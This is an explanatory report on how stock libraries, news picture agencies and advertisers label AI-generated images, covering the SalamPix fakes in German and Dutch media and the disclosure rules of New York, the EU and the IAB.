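Freepik renamed itself Magnific in 2026 and is now also an AI image generator. Its flag covers more than Adobe's, because contributors must tag anything made wholly or partly with AI. Magnific's *AI generated resources* warns that the company may reject files without the right tag. Unlike Adobe, Magnific lets contributors put "AI generated" in the title.

The tag also has legal consequences for the customer. Freepik excludes AI content from its standard legal protection for stock images, so a business that licenses an untagged AI picture may wrongly believe it has that protection.

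Creative Market asks sellers whether they made a product, or one of its key features, "primarily" with generative AI. It warns that a wrong answer may hurt a shop's reputation and sales, whereas Adobe threatens to close the account.

Getty Images banned AI submissions in September 2022 and removed earlier ones. Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that Getty cited open questions about copyright in the output and rights in the training pictures. PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* reports that Getty extended the ban a year later to the Firefly tools in Photoshop. Stocksy is just as strict and forbids contributors from using Generative Fill even to remove a logo.

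These differences matter most for pictures that are only partly AI. The table shows what would happen to three versions of the flooded street.

| Library | Made entirely by AI | Real photograph with AI water added at the edges | Real photograph with a logo removed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | On sale with a flag | On sale, no flag required | On sale, no flag required |
| Magnific | On sale with a flag | On sale with a flag | On sale, probably with a flag |
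| Creative Market | Seller answers "yes" | "No", unless the water is a key feature | Seller answers "no" |
| Getty Images (2023 rule) | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Stocksy | Banned | Banned | Banned |

A buyer who sees no flag therefore has to know which library the picture came from before drawing any conclusion from it.

A library that bans AI pictures still has to check for them. Creative Bloq reported that Getty at first relied on users to report AI pictures while it worked with C2PA on a filter. A ban also means that honest sellers lose more sales. A designer who tells Adobe that a picture is AI-made loses the buyers who filter out AI, but can't sell it through Getty at all if they disclose this there.

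### Libraries that sell their own generator's pictures

Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* says the company refuses AI pictures from contributors because nobody can prove ownership of them. Shutterstock adds that it can't verify which model made most AI content, so it can't ensure the artists behind the training data get paid.

Shutterstock nevertheless sells AI pictures. When a customer makes one with its generator, Shutterstock also adds it to the collection for others to license. Bauernschmitt counted 9.1 million AI items there in March 2026, or 1.7% of 542.9 million. DepositPhotos similarly rejects AI images from outside contributors but offers AI content through a partner, Bria.ai.

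Shutterstock knows when its own generator made a picture, so it can set the flag without relying on a contributor's declaration. But contributors can still pass off pictures from other generators as photographs, and Shutterstock has to catch these as any other library would.

Shutterstock's editing tools create another gap in the record. A customer can use AI to extend an ordinary photograph before downloading it. The edited version goes only to that customer, not into the catalogue. The catalogue entry correctly shows no AI for the original photograph, so people who later receive the customer's file cannot learn from the entry that part of the image was made by AI.

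Smaller agencies mostly avoid these problems by not selling AI pictures. Twelve German agencies told Bauernschmitt how many pictures they had. Only two offered any made by AI, a total of 3,050 out of the agencies' 20.7 million pictures.

### When a correct flag doesn't help

In November 2023 Kirschner (2023) reported for Business Insider, in *AI-generated Adobe stock images depicting the Israel and Palestine conflict*, that Adobe was selling AI images of the Israel-Hamas war. Belshaw's *AI generated images in a time of war* quotes a Vice article about one of these images, found by the Australian outlet Crikey. The image showed a cloud of dust, and people were already passing it off online as a real photograph, although its title on Adobe Stock included the words "generative ai".

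The contributor had truthfully declared that the picture was made by AI, and the library's page showed this, but the information was lost after the picture left Adobe. An Adobe spokesperson pointed to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials. Belshaw objected that this leaves the problem to users, and that people who want to spread disinformation will look for ways around the credentials.

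In response, Hayward (2023) announced on Adobe's forum on 22 November, in *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines*, that the library would not accept AI content whose title implies a real news event. The rule makes it harder to find a fake picture of Gaza by searching for the name. But a contributor can title the same picture of a dust cloud "Explosion in a city", and a blogger who licenses it can write "Gaza" underneath. Adobe now also keeps "generative AI" out of titles, so someone who copies the title as a caption doesn't repeat a false location, but doesn't disclose that AI made the picture either.

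A second controversy followed in October 2025, when the Guardian published *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025). Health professionals told the paper that AI images of extreme poverty and of survivors of sexual violence were flooding stock sites, and that leading aid organisations were increasingly using them. According to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025), a search for "poverty" on Freepik returned only AI images. The researcher Arsenii Alenichev said organisations choose such images because they are cheap and nobody has to ask for consent.

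Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, told the Guardian that consumers drive the demand and that the platform isn't responsible. "It's like trying to dry the ocean," he said, adding that the company makes an effort. He has a point about how the images are used, since Freepik doesn't design the charities' campaigns, but Freepik does decide what its search displays. If a charity searches for "poverty" and sees only AI pictures, it has to look further for a photograph of a real person.

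Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* describes a later University of East Anglia study of 171 AI images from 17 voluntary organisations. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images. An organisation that chooses AI to avoid asking for consent knows it is buying AI images, so a more accurate flag wouldn't change its choice. Donors would learn that the images were AI-generated only if the charity told them.

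### How AI pictures changed the market

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock platform that began to accept AI images in December 2022. They don't name it, but its 33% royalty and its ban on AI in editorial content match Adobe Stock's. They used 1,841 search terms to collect about 3.3 million images by 62,124 artists. Of the terms, 395 were brand names such as Starbucks, for which the platform did not allow AI images, and the rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball".

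Goldberg and Lam used the brand names to estimate what would have happened without AI. Suppose monthly uploads rose from 40 to 80 for an ordinary term and from 40 to 50 for a brand name. The method assumes that the ordinary term would also have gained ten without AI, so it attributes the other 30 to AI's arrival. Goldberg presented revised estimates a year later in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

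| Effect of allowing AI images | May 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| All sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | A substantial fall | −28% |

The figures changed a great deal in size between the two versions, but not in direction. If both of the newer sales figures start from 100 sales a month, the platform would now make 182 sales a month, 72 non-AI and 110 AI. Photographers who don't use AI clearly lost business, but the platform's income may not have grown as fast as its sales because customers pay by subscription.

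Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how often. If photographers switched from photographing tennis balls to Starbucks cafés to escape the competition, uploads for the brand names rose, and the study overstates the losses elsewhere. The study also assumes that the AI flags are correct. If some contributors hid their use of AI, their images were counted as human work, and human production fell by more than the estimated 15%.

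Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art, provides similar evidence. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool uploaded less after a prominent image generator launched, partly because their illustrations lost viewers' attention. Comic artists, who have to keep a consistent style from one picture to the next, were less affected.

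### Why a seller might leave the box empty

Goldberg and Lam give three reasons to trust the flags. People and software screen every upload. A contributor who lies can lose the account and every image in it. And all images cost the same, so an unflagged picture doesn't fetch a higher price.

The third reason is weaker than it looks, because the filter reduces how many customers see a flagged picture. Suppose 30% of buyers exclude AI images, and a contributor's flagged pictures earn $700 a year from the rest. Without the flag, they could earn about $1,000. If losing the account would cost the contributor $2,100 in future income, lying pays as long as the yearly chance of getting caught is below one in seven ($300/$2,100).

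The threat of losing an account works best on contributors who have earned a good income for years, while someone who joined last week has almost nothing to lose. Adobe's upload limits help because they make a good track record valuable and could restrict how much a newcomer uploads.

Some buyers also look specifically for AI pictures, so Freepik tells contributors that the AI tag will bring them more downloads. If as many buyers searched only for AI pictures as excluded them, the financial reason to lie about how a picture was made would largely disappear.

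The library's incentives are mixed. In the German thread *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025), a photographer argued that Adobe doesn't care about missing flags because it earns money on every picture it sells. But Adobe also loses money when people like Al Yonder stop trusting the library. Deleting a few million mislabelled pictures would hardly affect a collection of 894 million, but finding them without refusing honest work is difficult.

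Stock pictures are also becoming a smaller part of these companies' business. Adobe's president, David Wadhwani, told investors in early 2026 that the traditional stock business "saw a steeper decline than we expected", according to Pieter12 in *Adobe's AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business*. In June Magnific announced about 105 job cuts in Spain as it moved from stock images to generation, according to Eurofound (2026). A company in that position has less reason to spend money checking old catalogues.

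### Cheaper ways to improve the flag

Al Yonder wanted Adobe to make suppliers prove that their pictures are not AI before labelling them that way. Many honest photographers couldn't prove this, because their cameras don't sign files and they may have deleted the originals. But a library could make proof optional. Contributors who supply a camera's original file or a layered drawing could get a "checked" label, and everyone else could sell as before. Buyers such as documentary makers could then search only for the checked pictures.

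MotionElements' *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* requires a separate account for AI content and doesn't let contributors withdraw a declaration that a file is AI. Contributors who sell both AI and other content make the choice once for each account, so they are less likely to forget to declare AI files, though they can still lie as easily.

Whatever the law requires, libraries could read the marks in uploaded files with little work. If a file's metadata says "Created using Generative AI", the library could tick the AI box itself and let the contributor object. Few sellers would falsely label their own photographs as AI, so such a mark is usually reliable. A missing mark wouldn't prove that a file was made without AI, since someone could have removed it, but the check would catch contributors who simply forgot to tick the box. The library could also write the flag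 into every AI file it delivers, including those that arrived without a mark, so that the newspaper's copy of the flooded street would at least contain the designer's declaration when downloaded.

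## Resale between picture agencies: trust in the supplier instead of checks on each image

If the library sells the picture of the flooded street through a second agency, that agency never deals with the designer or sees the tick boxes on the upload form. It has the file, the text stored in it, and its past experience with the library. Agencies rely mostly on that experience when deciding whether to accept a picture.

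### How pictures move from one agency to another

News picture agencies sell each other's work because none of them has photographers everywhere. An agency signs a contract with a foreign partner and adds the partner's pictures, called a *feed*, to its own database, where customers find them alongside the agency's other pictures. MVphotos, a Finnish agency that joined the European trade body CEPIC in 2026, represents more than 140 foreign agencies in Finland. The Italian agency NurPhoto distributes thousands of pictures a day through Getty Images, Reuters and Associated Press, according to HonestReporting, an advocacy group that monitors coverage of Israel.

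The first agency in the chain may not have taken the picture either. French agencies call a picture acquired from a third party a *récup*. In Kaptur, Melcher lists amateurs, social media accounts, charities and government press offices among the possible sources.

ANP handles 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies, an average of about 465 from each. A serious check, comparing a picture with others of the same place and running a detector, might take someone ten minutes. At that rate, checking every picture would take 10,000 hours of work a day, or 1,250 people working eight-hour days. ANP and other agencies therefore vet each supplier once and then treat whatever it sends as verified.

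In theory, several businesses still vouch for each picture, because the first agency vouches for the photographer, the second agency for the first, and the newspaper for the second. Suppose four businesses in a row each catch 70% of the fakes that reach them. Then 0.8% of the fakes would get past all four (0.3⁴). If only the first business checks and the other three rely on it, 30% would get through, although the chain would look the same from outside.

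Melcher estimates that the chain works for about 99.9% of pictures, but gives no source for the figure. At ANP's volume, the remaining 0.1% would be 60 pictures a day.

### Which text fields reach the newspaper

The credit, which names the businesses that supplied the picture, is usually the text that lasts longest. The picture website ImageLink Global has a photograph of a June 2025 state funeral in Tehran, with a caption that ends "Photo by SalamPix/ABACAPRESS.COM". SalamPix was the Iranian supplier and Abaca Press its French partner. A picture that *Der Spiegel* later withdrew had the credit "SalamPix / ABACAPRESS / picture alliance", which lists three agencies in the order they handled it.

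Other metadata fields are missing more often. IPTC's *Spiegel Online (German)* covers 20 pictures that its Metawatch crawler took from the magazine's website. Of the 20 files, 19 had the creator's name, 17 had a credit line, 11 had a copyright notice and one had a caption. Agencies normally supply a caption with every news picture, so the magazine's system probably copies it to the article page and leaves it out of the published file.

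None of the 20 files had an entry for the AI system used or its prompt. The sample may have contained no AI pictures, so this doesn't show that *Der Spiegel* removes such entries. But on this one website, an AI notice in the credit line would have been much more likely to reach readers' copies than one in the caption.

A credit shows who supplied a picture but not how it was made, so SalamPix's real photographs and AI images have the same credit.

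### SalamPix: from Tehran to *Der Spiegel*

SalamPix became notorious in March 2026, but some of its suspicious pictures are much older. In *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) examined one that supposedly shows protesters in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November 2022. Several people have deformed fingers, some of which look wooden, and the windows of a building don't line up. If the picture is AI-generated, as Baig and Kietzmann conclude, SalamPix was supplying such material more than three years before anyone raised the alarm.

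Another picture, with a caption dated 8 January 2026, supposedly shows an armed man in black firing at demonstrators in Tehran. The man's shoes don't match and part of his right hand is missing. When war broke out in late February between Iran and the US and Israel, demand for pictures from Iran rose sharply. SalamPix supplied an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a picture of an explosion in a Tehran street, and a portrait of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with his son Mojtaba.

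Abaca Press passed SalamPix's pictures to dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany, and the pictures also reached ANP in the Netherlands. *Der Spiegel* got its pictures through the German agencies, and the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws got them through ANP. Because the German agencies shared a supplier, finding the same picture at two of them was not independent confirmation, though an editor might have taken it as such.

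The Belgian agency Belga was the first to tell ANP that it had doubts about the material. According to Kaptur, ANP then checked the metadata, ran forensic tests and found several signs that pictures were not authentic. In early March it blocked all of the roughly 1,000 pictures from SalamPix.

The 1,000 images are the supplier's whole collection at ANP, and nobody has shown that all of them were fake. Blocking the whole supplier is an old precaution. In 2006 Reuters withdrew all 920 photographs by Adnan Hajj after he digitally thickened the smoke over Beirut in one of them. Blocking a supplier is fast, but it also removes genuine photographs, which matters when few photographers can work in a country.

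ANP alerted RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the pictures on its website and in its app. RTL removed them and published an explanation that identified each one. *Der Spiegel* asked Neuramancer, a German company that specialises in image forensics, to examine five suspicious pictures. The Decoder summarises the results:

| Picture | Neuramancer's finding |
|---|---|
| Iranian aircraft carrier from the air | Probably AI-generated |
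| Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba | Probably AI-generated |
| Embassy building in Niger | Probably AI-generated |
| Explosion in Tehran | Traces of Flux 2, an AI image tool |
| Iranian schoolgirls | No sign of AI |

*Der Spiegel* chose these five pictures because they looked suspicious, so the figure of four out of five can't be used to estimate the share of fakes in the rest of the collection. The embassy picture shows that the problem extended beyond war coverage.

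dpa Picture Alliance, Imago and ddp then blocked SalamPix too. Agencies sent out *kill notices*, messages that instruct customers to stop using a picture and remove it from anything already published. The affected outlets included *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Stern*, *Welt* and *taz*. DW found SalamPix pictures in its own articles, removed all of them and added a correction to each article. Its editor-in-chief, Mathias Stamm, said that DW had made a mistake in using them and that it acknowledges such mistakes openly.

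Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work. But the Iranian photographer who admitted feeding in pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform had also not told the agency where they came from. An editor would want to know that even if all the pictures were real photographs. In 2008 the Guards had already placed a doctored picture of a missile test with the French agency AFP. An extra rocket had been added, without AI, to hide a failed launch.

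The SalamPix pictures arrived without an AI label, and nobody along the way had removed one. The agencies failed to detect where the pictures came from. An automatic check at Abaca Press could have found the traces of Flux 2 if they were a watermark. If they were a statistical pattern in the pixels, someone would have had to run a forensic tool to find them.

The surviving metadata was useful afterwards. An agency can find every picture from SalamPix in its database with one search for that name in the credit. A newspaper can do the same if its archive has kept the credit. Without the credit, staff would have had to recognise the pictures by eye.

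### The German agency privilege

German publishers have a legal reason to rely on agencies. Under the *Agenturprivileg*, or agency privilege, a publisher who runs material from a recognised news agency without checking it is generally not liable if it turns out to be false. The rule is case law that German courts developed over about fifty years. The Federal Constitutional Court affirmed it, reasoning that the press could not report quickly and fully if it had to verify everything itself. Since the start of 2026, DW alone has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day, according to Baig and Kietzmann.

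Kaptur describes three limits on this protection. Publishers lose it once they have concrete reasons to doubt the material. They must remove the material quickly after the agency issues a correction or kill notice. And they must still take ordinary journalistic care, which means checking more when a report could seriously damage someone's reputation.

A magazine that publishes the picture of the Tehran explosion on Monday and receives a kill notice on Wednesday can probably rely on the privilege for Monday and Tuesday. If the picture is still online the following week, the privilege probably doesn't cover the days after the notice. An editor who had read the Dutch reports about SalamPix would be in a weaker position even before the notice arrived.

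It is harder to say what counts as a concrete reason for doubt in the picture itself. Baig and Kietzmann found that the writing on a wall and a car in one Tehran street scene was gibberish. An editor who reads Persian would notice this at once, but most German editors would not.

The doubt rule may also discourage checking. If a magazine runs an AI detector and gets a result of "60% likely AI", it has a reason to doubt the picture and may lose its protection if it publishes anyway, whereas it would have no such result on file if it had skipped the check. Courts could treat the missing check as a lack of care, but it is hard to argue that ordinary care requires a detector when hardly any newsroom runs one on agency pictures.

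The privilege also covers only part of the damage, because it protects a publisher only against claims from other people. *Der Spiegel*'s picture showed an aircraft carrier that doesn't exist, so no one depicted could sue, but the magazine still had to withdraw the picture, pay for the forensic tests and explain itself to its readers.

### Letters that make the agency liable

Kaptur reports that some German magazines have begun asking agencies to sign letters accepting full liability if a fake gets through, but it does not name the magazines.

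Melcher objects that a publisher who sends such a letter hands its own share of the responsibility back to the supplier. He also thinks it unfair to make agencies pay for a protection that the courts already give publishers. His main practical argument is that everyone in the chain has a reason to check while responsibility is shared, but if one business carries all of it, the others can stop checking.

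The second objection is only partly right. The privilege determines whether an injured person can claim from the publisher, while the letter determines whether the publisher or the agency bears the cost of a fake. That could include costs the privilege doesn't cover, such as a recalled print run.

The magazines also have a reasonable case. The agency chooses its partners, negotiates the contracts and earns money on each sale, while the magazine usually sees only a distant supplier's name in the credit. *Der Spiegel* had no contract with SalamPix and could not have inspected its work in Tehran. If a fake costs the agency money, the agency has a reason to check partners more carefully before signing with them.

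But a promise to pay is worth only what the agency can afford. The seven German agencies that reported their 2025 revenue to Bauernschmitt had a median of €250,000. One serious lawsuit could bankrupt a firm of that size. A large agency could pay, and would then probably demand the same letter from its own partners. Abaca Press would end up trying to recover the money from a small agency in Iran.

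Publishers are also often better placed to check individual pictures, because they need to check only the ones they use. The median publication in Bauernschmitt's survey ran 500 pictures a year. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The largest ran 400,000, which would need around 40 full-time staff, still far fewer than ANP's 1,250. A magazine that holds a signed letter has less reason to do these checks.

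A narrower letter could cover only what the agency controls. The agency could promise to vet each partner, keep the original supplier's name and any AI mark with the picture, and send kill notices within a few hours. The magazine would remain responsible for looking at what it prints. The BVPA, the German association of picture agencies, takes a similar position in its paper *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (24 June 2026). It acknowledges that isolated fakes reached news coverage through international distribution, and in the subtitle it calls for taking responsibility together.

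### What Bauernschmitt's survey can support

Melcher calls the agencies the cleanest link in the chain. He calls it ironic that publishers want agencies to accept liability, because publishers are the ones publishing fakes. He cites Bauernschmitt's finding that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI content, while AI images made up 0.015% of the catalogues that German agencies disclosed.

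Bauernschmitt, a professor at Hochschule Hannover, ran the survey online from 4 January to 28 February 2026. Ten professional associations helped invite participants. Of the 534 people who took part, 281 were photographers, 232 bought pictures for a publication or an advertising or PR agency, and 21 worked at picture agencies. dpa Picture Alliance, one of the agencies that had distributed the SalamPix pictures, paid for the study. According to Kaptur, Bauernschmitt ran the picture agency VISUM for fifteen years and chaired the German picture agencies' association before that.

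The table shows the picture buyers' answers in 2025 and 2026, with about 200 to 230 people answering each question.

| Picture buyers or their publications | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Have unintentionally published AI pictures or videos | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Have guidelines for AI tools | 38.6% | 55.7% |
| Plan to use AI pictures or videos | 46.2% | 56.6% |
| Published some AI pictures in the previous year | 44.1% | 66.8% |
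| AI share of all pictures published in the previous year | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The 23.6% is a share of respondents, so two editors at the same magazine would count as two. Only about half of the buyers worked for journalistic media, while 29% worked in advertising or PR and the rest for other publications. The survey has no breakdown of the figure by group, so the rate for newspapers and magazines could be higher or lower.

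The survey also closed a few days before ANP's block became public, so an editor who had published a SalamPix picture in January and still believed it was real would have answered "no".

The 0.015% figure comes from the twelve agencies that disclosed their holdings, and one agency held 3,000 of their 3,050 AI images. The other nine agencies in the survey gave no figures. Bauernschmitt estimates that Germany's agencies, excluding giants such as Adobe and Getty, offer about 475 million pictures, so the twelve catalogues cover about 4% of them.

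More importantly, agencies could count only the AI images they knew about. An agency would have counted SalamPix's pictures as photographs while they were on sale as photographs. The figure supports Melcher's point that most German agencies choose not to sell AI images, but it can't show how many they sell by mistake.

The buyers' plans to use AI don't determine who should pay for a fake either. A magazine that illustrates an article about loneliness with a labelled AI picture is still entitled to a real photograph when it orders one from Tehran.

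### Checking suppliers more than once

Vetting a supplier made more sense when faking a convincing news picture took skill and time. Now a supplier that was honest when it signed the contract can start using an image generator the next day, or receive AI pictures from a photographer.

An agency could test a random sample from each partner instead of checking every picture. Suppose 5% of a supplier's pictures are fake and the agency examines 50 of them each month. If a careful check catches 70% of fakes, the agency has an 83% chance of finding at least one in the first month (1 − 0.965⁵⁰). ANP has 129 partners, so it would need to make 6,450 checks a month. About seven full-time staff could do these at ten minutes each.

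The sample would also produce false alarms. If the checks wrongly flag 5% of real photographs, an honest supplier would have two or three pictures flagged each month. Before blocking a supplier, the agency should therefore ask for the camera's original files, which SalamPix would have had trouble providing for the aircraft carrier picture.

Agencies are starting to learn these techniques. CEPIC held a webinar on AI detection and its limits in October 2026, and a members-only one in November with Alexander Schippers, a forensic image expert at ANP. It also helped launch Provenancefortrust, a platform where media companies can verify a file's origin, author and declared use of AI. CEPIC's own study of the project found that it is still difficult to fit such tools into editorial work at scale and in a way that holds up legally.

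Lack of money is a further obstacle to checking images. The Finnish news agency STT will close its news and picture operations in March 2027 after sustained losses, with 89 jobs expected to go. Finnish newspapers will then probably depend more on resellers of foreign pictures, who are more steps removed from the photographer.

Spot checks work poorly against a supplier who rarely cheats. If only one picture in a thousand is fake, checking 50 pictures a month gives about a 5% chance of finding a fake that month. To catch that picture, an editor would have to examine it before publication, even though it came from an agency the newspaper has trusted for years.

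## Advertising: what the agency knows, what the client is told and what the audience sees

A picture agency that buys from a distant supplier may never learn whether AI made a picture. An advertising agency can usually find out by asking the person who made the picture, because it commissioned the work. But often nobody asks, and that person may be a retoucher two firms removed from the advertiser.

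### How the knowledge gets lost

Suppose an insurer orders a campaign for flood cover from an advertising agency, which hires a production house to make the main picture. The production house's retoucher licenses a picture of a flooded street from a stock library, adds an actor photographed in a studio, and uses AI to extend the sky so that the slogan fits. The working file keeps each element on its own layer, so anyone who opens it can see that the street, the actor and the sky came from different places. If the retoucher named the street's layer after the library's asset number, anyone with the file can also look up the library's AI flag for that picture.

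The agency probably receives a flattened copy, in which the software has merged the layers into one picture. The street's Digital Source Type described the stock file and may not carry over to the new one. IPTC has a value for composites with synthetic elements, but the retoucher has to know about it and choose it. Content Credentials can list the stock picture as an ingredient, but this reveals the use of AI only if the library's copy was still marked as AI-made.

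The agency then adds the slogan and exports the advert in perhaps 30 shapes for newspapers, bus stops and phones, and each export can drop the metadata. The insurer's marketing department approves the campaign from slides, where nobody looks at metadata. A media buyer then uploads the files to the advertising platforms and answers their questions about AI, probably without having spoken to the retoucher.

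Paperwork would prevent much of this. ContentGrip's *IAB redraws the line for AI disclosure in advertising* suggests adding AI fields to creative briefs and requiring suppliers to declare synthetic elements. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the main trade association for digital advertising, wants agencies to record which AI tools they used, and what for, before a campaign starts. IAB's *AI Transparency* (2026) also calls for this record in the metadata of every file that involved AI, even if the audience needs no label. The written record matters more here than the metadata, which can be lost when a file is exported repeatedly.

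### New York: the duty depends on what the advertiser knows

New York was the first US state to require advertisers to disclose AI-generated people. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) took effect on 9 June 2026. It covers *synthetic performers*, which are figures created or altered with generative AI or other software to seem like human performers, but which viewers can't recognise as any particular real performer.

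If the retoucher replaces the photographed actor with an invented woman, New York's law requires the advert to "conspicuously disclose" that it contains a synthetic performer. The insurer owes no disclosure under this law if the actor stays, however much of the street is AI. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) notes that the law defines neither "conspicuous" nor "performance". It is therefore unclear whether an invented woman who only stands in a doorway is performing. The rule does not cover an AI double of a famous model, because viewers recognise her, but the model keeps any existing rights over her likeness.

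The duty falls on anyone who deals in "any property or service" and "produces or creates" an advertisement for it. This wording fits a shop that makes its own adverts. It fits the insurer and its agency less well, because the insurer didn't create the picture and the agency doesn't sell insurance. An older part of the same section also covers dealers who "directly or indirectly" cause others to make an advert, but the new part lacks these words. However, the older part counts a dealer's agent as a "person", so the duty could apply to the agency. A court would probably avoid a reading that leaves nobody responsible, but the text doesn't settle whether it would choose the insurer or the agency.

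The duty also applies only to someone with "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic. An insurer that never asks how the agency made the woman in the doorway can say it didn't know, so clients have a reason to leave the question out of their contracts. California's SB 1050, which cleared a committee in July 2026, would require a similar disclosure without the knowledge test, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*.

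The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. The penalty for the insurer's 30 versions would be $1,000 if they count as one advertisement, or $146,000 ($1,000 + 29 × $5,000) if each counts separately. The law names no enforcer and doesn't expressly let private people sue, so McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* predicts that the state attorney general or another authority will enforce it.

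Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services, billboards and other media that carry the advert have no duty to disclose. Audio adverts are exempt, as are adverts that use AI only to translate what a real performer says. A trailer for a film with synthetic performers needs no disclosure if it uses them as the film does.

### Europe: the duty depends on who controls the AI

The EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, which are realistic AI images, video or audio that could be mistaken for authentic. Under paragraph 14 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an agency to produce an advertisement and neither decides nor controls whether and how the agency uses AI. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will use them.

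An insurer that asks for "a family whose street has flooded" and leaves the rest to the agency therefore has no duty to label the picture. It would be in a different position if it wrote "use AI, we can't afford a shoot" and its staff then asked for changes to the prompts.

The same reasoning can move the duty another step down the chain. An agency remains the deployer when freelancers operate the AI on its behalf and under its control. But if it orders a picture from an independent production house, it could argue that its position is the same as the insurer's. If so, the legal duty would fall on the production house, which employs the retoucher but has no contract with the newspaper and no say in the final layout.

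Licensed stock makes this worse, because the Commission doesn't count people as deployers if they only receive AI content and had no authority over the system that made it. In the insurer's advert, the designer who made the street with AI uploaded it months earlier and has never heard of the campaign. The production house used AI only to extend the sky, an edit that the Commission generally considers minor in product advertising. The part of the picture most likely to mislead may therefore come from someone who can't label the advert.

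A contract can repair some of this, but the wording matters. Consider two clauses that the insurer might add:

- The agency must tell the insurer about any AI-generated element in the finished advert.
- The agency may use AI only for backgrounds, and only with the insurer's approval.

The first clause gives the insurer information but no control, so it shouldn't make the insurer a deployer in Europe. In New York, it could give the insurer the actual knowledge that triggers the duty there. The second clause gives the insurer a say in whether and how the agency uses AI, so a European authority could treat the insurer as a deployer. A client can therefore take on a legal duty by being cautious. The insurer may still prefer the second clause, since the public will blame it for a misleading advert whoever is legally the deployer.

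Trade associations seem to have published more on when to label than on how to word such contracts. IAB's *AI Governance and Risk Management Playbook* (2025) covers the risks companies should manage when they adopt AI for common advertising tasks. The Commission recommends contracts for a later step in the chain, when a deployer's advert passes through several businesses. The deployer should take proportionate measures, such as setting conditions for distribution partners, so that its label is still clear when the audience first sees the advert. In the insurer's campaign, the agency could forbid the newspaper to crop out the label.

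### IAB's test of materiality

The IAB published its voluntary disclosure framework in January 2026 and a second version on 18 August. Both use a *materiality* test, which the use of AI meets if it could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made, regardless of how many AI tools were involved.

IAB combines this test with fixed rules. Any realistic image or video generated from a prompt needs a label, even if people edited it heavily afterwards. Ordinary retouching doesn't need one, and neither does a new background that leaves the product's appearance unchanged. A furniture retailer that generates both the sofa and the room needs to label the image, but a supplement company can put a photographed bottle in an AI-generated kitchen without a label.

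The background rule is easier to apply to a bottle, which has a clear outline, than to an insurance policy, which has no appearance. The flood could be background to the slogan or a claim about the danger that the policy covers. IAB also allows a hotel to remove tourists from its footage and improve the sunset without a label, but a guest who books because the beach looks empty has reason to feel misled. The Commission also usually considers removing passers-by a minor edit. However, it treats a generated product image as a deep fake if it can mislead people by making the product look better than it is, and the beach is part of a hotel's product.

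Caroline Giegerich, who led IAB's working group, told AdExchanger that one document can't list every possible use of AI. AdExchanger's *IAB's new AI regulations give advertisers a starting point* objects that the framework leaves the decision to human reviewers without addressing how hard it can be to make.

The table compares IAB's position with the two sets of legal rules.

| Advertisement | IAB framework | EU guidelines | New York law |
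|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed sofa in an AI-generated room | No label | No label, unless the picture misleads about the sofa | Not covered |
| Sofa and room both generated from a prompt | Label | Label if the picture can mislead about the sofa | Not covered |
| Invented, realistic woman in the main role | Label | Label if the audience could take her for real | Disclosure, if the advertiser knows |
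| Authorised AI double of a living celebrity praising a product | No label | Label | Not covered if viewers recognise the celebrity |
| Talking mice arguing about cheese | No label | No label | Not covered |

The clearest conflict is over a celebrity's AI double. IAB reasons that the double doesn't mislead people because they know an endorsement is paid and scripted, but a viewer may also assume that the celebrity stood in front of a camera and held the product. IAB tells advertisers to follow the stricter law where one applies, according to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026). A brand that wants one version of its advert for every country will therefore have to label the double everywhere.

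IAB's framework places responsibility on the organisation that creates the advertising content, which can't delegate it. When an agency creates and controls the content for a client, both may share the responsibility. This is more useful than New York's wording, because neither can simply shift the responsibility to the other. But IAB can't enforce its framework, so shared responsibility has consequences only if the contract or the law provides them.

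### What the advertising platforms ask and show

IAB wants advertisers to add two entries to a file's Content Credentials. One records whether the use of AI was material, and the other records whether the advertiser applied a label. A platform could then automatically stop an advert if the use of AI was material ("met") but the advertiser hadn't applied a label ("no"). Software can add the date and the tool's name, but a person has to make both decisions.

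Platforms mostly can't use such entries yet. PPC Land reports that platforms turn credentials into visible labels mainly for content made with their own tools, not for files from elsewhere. If the platform shows no label, IAB considers the advertiser's obligation unmet. The agency's safest option is to print "AI-generated" in the picture itself.

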